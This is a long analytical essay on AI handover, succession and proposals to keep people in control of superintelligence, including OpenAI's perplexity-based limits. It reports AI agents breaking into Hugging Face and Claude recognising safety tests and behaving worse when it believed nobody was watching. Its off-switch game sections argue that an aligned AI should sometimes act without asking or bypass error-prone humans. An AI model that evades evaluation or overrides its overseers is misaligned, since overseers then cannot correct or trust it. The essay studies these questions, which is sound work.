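*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans. Yet in September Suleyman had sharply criticised Anthropic for making Claude appear to have desires, values and a sense of self, according to TRT Haber's *Microsoft*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that summer, and Suleyman asked people to imagine how much more dangerous such agents would be if they believed their welfare and rights were under attack. Anthropic could answer that even the subordinate AI Suleyman wants would need some values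 of its own to recognise a coup and refuse to take part.

The charge against rivals is partly fair, since OpenAI and Meta promise to extend each person's abilities while building systems that do more and more without people's involvement. But Amodei also wrote that AI companies' products do not differ materially in how far they automate tasks. If so, his distinction between AI doing the work and people governing has not set Anthropic's products apart in that respect. Tests by Sturgeon and colleagues showed that the companies' models do differ in how readily they hand important decisions back to the user.

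### His earlier remarks

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* says Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. He did defend his remark about weapons, but he did not address the others. The table compares the remarks Mills collected with the line Amodei drew in November. The earliest remark comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei dates to October 2024.

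| When | What Amodei said | Task or government? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | In one possible economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, a judgment that could derive from human values | Close to government, which does much of this now through taxes and benefits |
| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research and give orders to people or to other AI systems | A task, but with authority over people |
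| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Mostly tasks |
| February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | Both, since the use of force is a power of the state |

The first remark is the hardest to reconcile with his denial, but he offered it as one possibility. In the same essay, he wrote at length about using AI to strengthen democracy, for example by collecting citizens' opinions and helping them find common ground. On weapons, he replied that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used for autonomous weapons, even when it faced legal sanctions. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

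Anthropic's own work is a test of Amodei's limit on recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, the company stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next. People may still choose what to build and check the results, so this is not yet what he warned about. But the percentage does not show how closely, if at all, engineers check the code.

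Checking also gets harder as Claude's share of the code rises. At 90 per cent, Claude writes nine lines for every line a person writes, and at 99 per cent it writes 99. If the engineers keep writing as much as before, the rise from 90 to 99 per cent would give them eleven times as much of Claude's code to review.

### Handover and succession

Amodei has not argued for either handover or succession. Handover is the transfer of decisions about society from people to AI. The employees Mills's sources described would support some handover for people's own good. Succession goes further, because AI would replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not that was good for people.

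Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that belief in a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of those who hold it think a handover would be good, so many are presumably predicting it without recommending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, made an early proposal close to handover in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested building a superintelligence to carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, arguing that people's present wishes are a poor guide to what they would want on reflection. People would still supply the values, and the machine would work out what followed from them.

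The computer scientist Richard Sutton has made the best-known recent case for succession, first in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He argued that no single body decides for all of humanity, so nobody can enforce a common plan. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession by AI, or by AI-augmented people, is inevitable. He thought people could welcome it as a new stage in the history of the universe and take pride in AI as their offspring.

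The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared intelligent machines to humanity's children in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected people to live off the machines' labour for a while and then fade away, like aged parents. Daniel Faggella, who writes and podcasts about AI, would accept only a "worthy successor" to humanity. Among other things, it would have to be conscious, because otherwise the universe might fill up with intelligent machines that can't enjoy anything.

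Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it may not be good, and people may have no reason to hurry it along. The comparison with children is also weaker than it sounds. Parents hope their children will outlive them, but they do not expect their children to push them aside, and they usually have some reason to think their children will care about them.

Amodei is closer to Sutton's premises than his denial might suggest. In January 2026 he called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, and thought AI could be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. In June he wrote that intelligence brings enormous power. To avoid Sutton's conclusion, he has to rely on developers to train AI that leaves governing to people, and on laws that require it.

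### Governing work that people no longer do

The main objection to Amodei's view is that people cannot govern work that they neither do nor understand. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament could then keep its powers while its members voted on reports they could not understand.

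A defender of Amodei's view can reply that people already govern experts. Most voters could not design a bridge, and company directors oversee engineers whose work they could not do. They can do this because they can look at the results, ask a second expert and replace any who fail. Self-driving cars fit this pattern well, because nobody has to understand the software to count crashes per mile, and a city can withdraw its permission if there are too many.

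That works because crashes happen often enough to count, people notice them at once, and each does limited damage. A flaw in an AI system that designs other AI systems might stay hidden until it had spread to all of them. Inspectors could miss it because a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it think that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. This weakens his comparison with aviation, since an aeroplane flies the same way whether or not an inspector is aboard. Anthropic hopes to find such flaws by studying what happens inside its models, but voters would then have to trust the people who study them.

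Having a second AI check the first one's work may not help much either. Amodei notes that AI companies share many training methods and that most systems may come to derive from a few base models, so the systems could fail in the same way at the same time. If an AI reviewer misses one dangerous flaw in ten, adding a second reviewer with independent blind spots would reduce the misses to one in a hundred, but adding one with identical blind spots would leave them at one in ten.

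Replacing an AI expert also gets harder once no human experts are left. A hospital without human surgeons can replace its AI only with another AI. Senior people mostly learn to supervise by doing junior work, so if AI takes half of entry-level jobs, fewer people will know enough to supervise it twenty years later.

AI's speed may also make it hard for people to govern. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the three months a parliament might spend debating a law, such a system could do work that would take a person 2.5 to 25 years. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can cope with AI companies and accepts that voters may lose influence once the economy no longer needs their work.

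His proposals would help with some of this. Someone challenging a government decision would do better with AI as capable as the government's, but she would be relying on one AI to explain another. Limits on recursive self-improvement would give legislatures more time.

The reply about experts therefore holds much better for some kinds of work than for others. Before people hand over a task, they should ask whether AI does it better and whether they would notice it going wrong in time to stop it. Driving could meet both conditions long before AI research does. An AI system might plan a country's energy supply better than any official, but people could need thirty years to find out whether it did.

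## The view that AI's lead over people should be limited

An official can judge an energy plan more easily if the AI that drew it up is only somewhat better at planning than she is. She can ask why the plan includes two new nuclear stations and follow the answer. If the AI is so far ahead that no explanation would help her, she can still approve or reject the plan, but without good grounds. Several senior people at AI companies have concluded that developers should keep AI from getting that far ahead, even if it behaves well.

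If they are right, every other form of integration is at risk, because each requires people to understand enough to choose a goal, refuse a bad bargain or notice a failing policy. People could probably do these things with AI somewhat better than they are, but not with AI far enough ahead. Elon Musk accepts this. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes him predicting in 2025 that "AI's gonna be in charge", because he found it hard to imagine people in charge of something vastly more intelligent than all of them combined. Supporters of a limit treat this prospect as a reason not to build such a machine.

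AI's lead over people matters most when they can't check its work, and checking work is often easier than doing it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 160 years. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, the proof passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians reportedly consider it almost certainly valid. Computers can't check whether a pension reform is fair in the same way. A single limit on AI's lead would therefore be too strict for some kinds of work or too loose for others.

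### Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, who once expected people to keep up with AI by augmenting their brains, made the case for human primacy in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. OpenAI, his employer, published an essay based on the lecture on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. Ball imagines a company whose AI could do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than competitors whose staff use AI as an aid. If people only slow such a company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop taking part.

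Suppose a company pays $200 to have a manager review each contract its AI negotiates. A bad contract costs $10,000, and she catches every one. If the AI gets one contract in twenty wrong, each review saves $500 on average, so the company keeps the reviews. If the AI gets one in a thousand wrong, each review saves only $10 on average and still costs $200. A rival that drops the reviews can charge less, and soon no company can afford them. Ball expects that if this happened across the economy, the market might come to serve machines' demands at least as much as people's.

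The example also shows the drawback of a limit: holding the AI at one mistake in twenty keeps the manager's job worthwhile only because the AI goes on making mistakes. A society might accept those mistakes in contracts. But if the same limit applied to a program that diagnoses cancer, the mistakes would be missed tumours, and a supporter of limits would have to explain why human primacy justifies the deaths that would result.

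Ball leaves open what would happen after people lost their primacy. Machines might care about people and share the wealth with them, or a few people might end up with nearly all the power. He calls the expectation of this loss a "silent consensus" because people in the industry usually whisper it or leave it unsaid. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in the lecture that they expect the loss because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

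Ball's evidence against inevitability is that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers would have expected. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, he argues, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This is weak evidence, because Ball was guessing at forecasts that nobody made. His own argument also implies that displacement would be slow at first, since owners have no reason to remove people until AI does better without them. He admitted that he could be wrong and said that if autonomous companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to be abandoned.

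Ball's positive argument, according to the student magazine The Harvard Salient, is that people built civilisation and so are entitled to go on running it. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism". The magazine's critic shared his conclusion but thought Ball had failed to defend it, because he valued human activity only for being human and gave no role to virtue. Ball hopes AI will help people ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded", but the critic replied that knowing more would not make anyone care about other people's freedom.

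The critic is right that building something gives people only a weak claim to keep control of it. But virtue is a riskier basis for human primacy. If people ought to rule because they are good, they should give up control as soon as somebody builds a more virtuous AI. Ball's version avoids this problem because it does not require people to earn their primacy.

### Wang and Altman against a handover

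Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, published a similar warning on 22 November. He thought AI was already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only specialised know-how, experiments and what he called "plumbing". He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without constraint, or superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He rejected a "handover" of society to superintelligence and called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and developers need only make it safe.

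Wang wanted the industry to leave its "default path", but his post did not describe another one. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who complained that Wang did not commit Meta to slowing down or ask governments to step in. Fithian wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models, and negotiations with China to make the halt international.

The next day Wang was slightly more specific. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving people rather than on recursive self-improvement (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). That would restrain a company only if the share were large enough. A company with ten million chips could devote 95 per cent of them to its users and still have half a million left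 for AI that improves itself.

Altman objected to the most attractive kind of handover, in which people give up their agency in return for cures and comfort. "I don't want to be a Labrador," he said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In early November he also opposed a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding, which resembles one of the economies Amodei described in 2024. He wrote that the need to keep people in control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

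Nine years earlier, Altman had argued that nobody could stop superhuman AI and that people should merge with it. He now thought people could hold it back, though he admitted that limits did not naturally excite him.

### OpenAI's two principles

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a proposal for the whole industry in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and asked every other leading laboratory to promise the same.

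Most safety policies already contain something like the requirement for safeguards. That requirement would let AI get arbitrarily far ahead of people, as long as developers could show at every step that it was safe. The limit on AI's lead over people is more unusual, because it would apply even to perfectly aligned AI.

Under this view, the limit would rise as confidence in safety methods increases and as human capabilities grow. The first condition could make the limit redundant. If confidence in safety is enough to raise it, developers only have to show that their safeguards work, as they would without a limit. The effect of the second condition depends on whether human capabilities include what people can do with AI. If only unaided abilities count, the limit will hardly move. If abilities with AI count too, each new model raises the limit for the next. Suppose an unaided person scores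 100 on some scale and AI may lead by 50, so the limit is 150. With the help of an AI at 150, people reach 140, and the limit becomes 190. With an AI at 190, they reach 170, and the limit becomes 220.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor the model. Researchers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while solving a problem. Brockman has said that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. As an example of what developers should have to achieve before going further, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects AI to help with this research, but not enough for it to keep up with improvements in the models, which could accelerate sharply as soon as 2027, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI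 Safety Limits* reported.

Monitoring is a sensible place to start because it tests whether people can still tell what a system is doing. But AI systems will increasingly do the monitoring, so developers could meet the threshold because one model can follow another, even if the people in charge understand neither.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Thresholds require a measure of how capable a model is. Altman and Brockman prefer perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had argued for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

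A language model reads text as tokens and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.125 also scores 4, even though its average probability is higher, at about 0.31, because the formula heavily penalises low probabilities on correct tokens.

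OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the part inside the square brackets. The table's conversions of OpenAI's figures assume natural logarithms, as is usual. The probabilities are geometric means.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
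| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | New capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Perplexity tracks ability because a model has to learn a good deal about a subject to predict text about it. To guess the next line of a program, it helps to know what the program is for. Pachocki argues that pretraining, the first stage of training, creates most of a model's abilities, and that developers then use other techniques to draw them out. He also expects perplexity to stay useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4 got close to the maximum score on the tests that researchers used for GPT-2, but researchers can still measure how well any newer model predicts text.

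He acknowledged that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where dangerous abilities might begin.

Perplexity also misses much of AI's progress. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reasoning training, which comes after pretraining. If governments had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023, they would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists this weakness himself, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations too. A company that reached the limit could also put more effort into the training that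 perplexity does not capture.

Scores are hard to compare between companies because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a paragraph equally well, each with negative log probabilities that sum to 80. A model that splits the paragraph into 100 tokens would have a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that splits it into 80 would have 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested dividing by the text's length in bytes instead, which is the same for every company.

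Companies would also have to use the same text, since some kinds of writing are easier to predict than others. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. If OpenAI published the code, other companies could train on it, which would improve their scores without making their models smarter. Microsoft used the code with OpenAI's permission. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two scores are directly comparable because both companies divide text in the same way. An independent tester could perhaps keep a secret text and run every company's models on it.

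An improvement of the same size also matters more at lower scores. Log-perplexity cannot reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.6, a drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would close about a fifth of the remaining distance, as would a drop four times as large, from 0.99 to 0.91. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so regulators would have to place thresholds closer together there, but without knowing the floor they could not tell how close.

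Even if developers solved all these problems, perplexity would not measure how far AI is ahead of people. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", but psychologists set IQ scores by comparing people with one another, and there is no human average for perplexity. Such an average would probably be misleading, because an excellent programmer might be poor at giving odds on the exact next token in someone else's code, and a model that beat her at this might be unable to do her job. Perplexity can show that one model is more capable than another, but to set a limit relative to people, someone would also have to test what people can do, especially what they can still understand and check.

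### Who would agree, and who would enforce it

Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI has proposed a number for the first limit. InfoCom adds that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair description of what binds OpenAI today. But a number would be premature while companies cannot compare their scores, and OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to make comparison possible.

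OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement than the 2026 proposal. It suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could inspect and audit the largest projects. A cap on yearly growth gives people time to adapt, but it doesn't limit how large AI's lead can eventually become. The 2026 proposal addresses the size of the lead but does not provide for inspections.

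Other companies have so far offered little support. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that no other developer had agreed to the plan when Pachocki published it. Microsoft later supported the plan's transparency and published its own score, but this does not commit it to stopping at a particular score. Anthropic has published no scores. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of specific capabilities, and that legal restrictions following its stock-market listing may prevent it from commenting until 14 December.

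OpenAI answers that under shared standards, caution would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. It says it made its September pause without knowing what precautions its competitors were taking. If it alone stopped at 0.70, a less careful company could pass it a few months later. This explains why OpenAI wants an agreement, but its promise has not yet been tested without one.

Countries face the same difficulty, and many people argue against limits by saying that China would build superintelligence first. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Ball answered this in September 2026 by asking whether he should be jealous that another country might be faster at building machines it could not control either. This is a good answer if both governments believe the machines would be uncontrollable, but a government that trusts its own engineers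 to control them will still be tempted to go ahead.

The Harvard Salient's critic feared that limits would create a monopoly. Ball had discussed restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, and the critic expected OpenAI to be among those few. A cap on capability would bind the leading company first and let others catch up, but secrecy and licensing would make it harder for newcomers to compete. The effect on competition would therefore depend largely on how governments enforced the cap. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold, which would at least spare small developers.

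The Pro-Human AI Declaration, issued in 2026 by a broad coalition outside the leading companies, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and clear public support for it. It also calls for off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that can improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee AI.

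| Proposal | What it would limit | What would allow more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The yearly growth of AI's capability | The passage of time |
| Zuckerberg, as Wang reported in 2026 | The share of computing power spent on recursive self-improvement | Not stated |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | AI's capability relative to people | Greater confidence in safety, and more capable people |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Any development of superintelligence | Scientific agreement on safety and control, and public support |

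The Declaration is stricter than OpenAI's proposal for now, because developers would have to stop before making their case. It could be looser later, because it would set no limit on how far superintelligence could get ahead of people if scientists agreed that it was controllable and the public approved. OpenAI's first principle could still restrict superintelligence, but only if "relative to people" meant something testers could measure. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they did not say how society would decide, or what a company should do if two countries chose different limits.

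## Whether aligned AI would be enough

OpenAI's proposed limit would restrict even perfectly aligned AI, which can seem pointless. If an AI pursues what people value, and people value having a say in their own lives, the AI should protect that say without being limited. Integration would then follow from alignment and require no separate work.

This is a strong argument, partly because it doesn't depend on people being useful. An aligned AI could leave a father to teach his daughter to read, even if it could teach her faster, because it would know he wanted to. It would also know that hardly anyone wants to help run the sewage works. No law could make that distinction for each person. And if people would be better off with AI that was less far ahead of them, an aligned AI should advise them to slow down.

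But by this argument, aligned AI would protect human agency only if people value that agency, and the result also depends on what the AI is aligned with. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) lists six things an AI could be aligned with. The table applies them to a woman whose AI could choose how to invest her pension.

| The AI is aligned with her | It leaves the choice to her if |
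|---|---|
| Instructions | She tells it to |
| Intentions | She means to choose for herself, even if she worded her request badly |
| Revealed preferences | Her past behaviour suggests that she likes choosing |
| Informed preferences | She would want to choose if she were rational and well informed |
| Interests | Choosing is good for her, whether or not she wants to |
| Values | She or her society believes that people ought to make such choices |

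If an AI is aligned with a person's interests or with values, preserving her agency could be part of alignment itself, although the AI might then hand back a decision she would rather not make. If it is aligned with any of the other four targets, she keeps her agency only as long as she wants it, or would want it on reflection.

Developers still train models partly on people's ratings of replies, which are close to revealed preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or making value-laden decisions for them. Short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want. But the researchers also say that many people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case an AI aligned with their preferences would be right to decide for them.

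### A machine that needs to be taught

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal model of alignment, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching what she does. It learns what she wants without adopting her desires as its own. For example, if she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her some.

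Because the person and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it. In one example, she makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that expects to be taught can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching the robot lowers the value of her own output by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

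In this model, integration is part of solving alignment, since the robot can't serve the human well without her help. But it needs her only while she knows something that it doesn't. In the example, the robot first learns from her and then works alone, and θ never changes. Her part is therefore temporary, as the human's part was in Licklider's account.

Later versions could keep her involved for longer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where most earlier work had ten or fewer, so the robot has far more to learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows her goals to change from round to round, and only she can observe them. If real people's goals change this way, people keep a role indefinitely. But a capable AI might predict a change in someone's goals before she noticed it herself, which would break the assumption that only she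 can observe them.

### When the machine should stop asking

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied this model to control. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the human never makes a mistake, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working even if nobody has ordered it to.

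Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

When e exceeds 0.4, this falls below 2, and the robot serves her better by acting alone. More generally, when the robot thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad, it should wait only if she makes mistakes less often than it would by going ahead.

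| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it should act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

As AI improves, it becomes more confident and should tolerate less human error. People also make more mistakes as the problems get harder. An official who can't follow an energy plan may do little better than a coin toss when judging it, and an AI that is 95 per cent reliable would then have a reason to bypass her for her own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the child an off switch. If AI becomes far enough ahead of adults, they will be in the toddler's position. This supports OpenAI's claim that even aligned AI may escape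 control, because the AI in the example has exactly the aims its designers wanted.

Designers could get the robot to wait for the human by making it underconfident, but it would then be less useful. Suppose the robot would be right 99 per cent of the time, but its designers make it only 60 per cent confident. If the human errs 30 per cent of the time, the robot will wait for her and earn 6.9, when it could have earned 9.8 by acting.

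A better reason to keep the human in charge is that the robot may misjudge how often she makes mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with a perfect model of a person does better by inferring what she wants than by following every order, unless she never makes a mistake. But they also found that if the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot becomes less obedient than it should be. For example, an AI planning a road might not know that people value an old orchard on the route. It would mistake their objections for errors and give them less weight as they kept objecting. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, and giving robots models that include more of the things people might care about.

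Himmelreich (2026), by contrast, argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people should commit in advance to defer to an AI's advice, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. His reason is that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice just when it would help most. Committing in advance may be right for narrow decisions with a good record of results. But Odysseus's crew untied him once they had passed the Sirens, and a society that bound itself to an AI would also need somebody able to tell when it was safe, or urgent, to stop deferring.

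### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 0.4 depends on several assumptions, some of which make the human's position look safer than it is. One is that she knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files for its user. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

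| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly aligned assistant should sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational user.

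If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and they would earn 2. They would also earn 2 if she told the assistant which version she had and it made every decision, so the payoffs are no reason to prefer that she decides. To decide correctly, she would also have to understand what the assistant tells her, which is easy for two kinds of code but could be impossible for an economic policy. Partial explanations aren't a reliable substitute, because Garber and colleagues also found cases in which limited communication makes the assistant defer less.

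Other assumptions are that asking doesn't itself lower the payoff and that the robot understands the answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If the robot mishears her 2 per cent of the time, asking yields about 39.7, so it should book without asking. Neth adds that an AI designed to be especially careful about the worst case might avoid asking, because the answer could mislead it.

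The calculation also gives no weight to her wish to decide for herself, which was the basis of the argument that agency follows from alignment. Suppose making the decision is worth 2 to her, whatever the result. With the original odds, the robot should then wait unless her error rate exceeds 0.6. At a rate of 0.5, deciding for herself gives her a worse result on average but leaves her better off overall, so an aligned AI would let her decide. But if the stakes are 1,000 instead of 10 and deciding is still worth 2, the threshold is 0.402. An AI that reasoned this way would leave small choices to people and take over the large ones, unless people valued self-government more as the stakes rose. Many people probably do, but the AI's designers would have to make sure that it took this into account.

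### Aligned with different people

All these models have only one human. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied machines that serve several people, and pointed out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to them. People may therefore gain by misleading the machine. For example, if an office AI averages the requested temperatures, and Ana wants 22 degrees while Ben wants 20, Ana can get her 22 by asking for 24. Fickinger and colleagues explore a partial remedy in which people demonstrate their preferences through actions that require some personal sacrifice. If Ana first had to spend a day at 24 degrees, for example, she would exaggerate less.

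Giving everyone their own AI avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose two farmers share an underground water supply, and each has a perfectly aligned AI that controls their own pump. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with the first farmer's listed first.

| | Second AI pumps lightly | Second AI pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| First AI pumps lightly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First AI pumps heavily | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

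Whatever the second AI does, the first gets more for its farmer by pumping heavily. Its farmer gets 5 instead of 3 if the second AI holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The same is true for the second AI, so both pump heavily and each farmer gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both AIs had held back. Neither AI has made a mistake or betrayed its farmer, and making them more loyal wouldn't help. Trivedi and colleagues argue that such failures are already widespread. They give the example of automated trading systems whose interactions produce the kind of instability seen in the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in US share prices in 2010.

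Two of the capabilities that Cooperative AI researchers study, commitment and institutions, would change the outcome. If each AI can bind itself to pump lightly provided the other does the same, the choice is between 3 each and 1 each, and both will accept. A promise alone would not be enough, because an AI that believed it would still gain by pumping heavily. An unconditional commitment would leave the farmer who made it with nothing. AIs might find conditional commitments easier to make than people do if they can inspect each other's code, though each would have to verify that the other was running the code it showed.

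A water authority could achieve the same result by fining heavy pumping. Any fine above 2 makes light pumping the better choice whatever the other AI does, but the fine would have to exceed 4 if the authority caught only half the offences. Each AI can also deter the other from pumping heavily by threatening to do so permanently after the first offence, provided there is at least a 50 per cent chance each season that the farms will face the same choice again.

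Another approach is to build AIs that care about both farmers. An AI that gave the neighbour's gains more than two-thirds of the weight it gave its own farmer's would always pump lightly. But it would do so even when the neighbour's AI took everything it could. Its own farmer would then be left with nothing and would probably replace it. An agreement among all farmers to use such AIs would solve this, but the agreement would then be serving as an institution.

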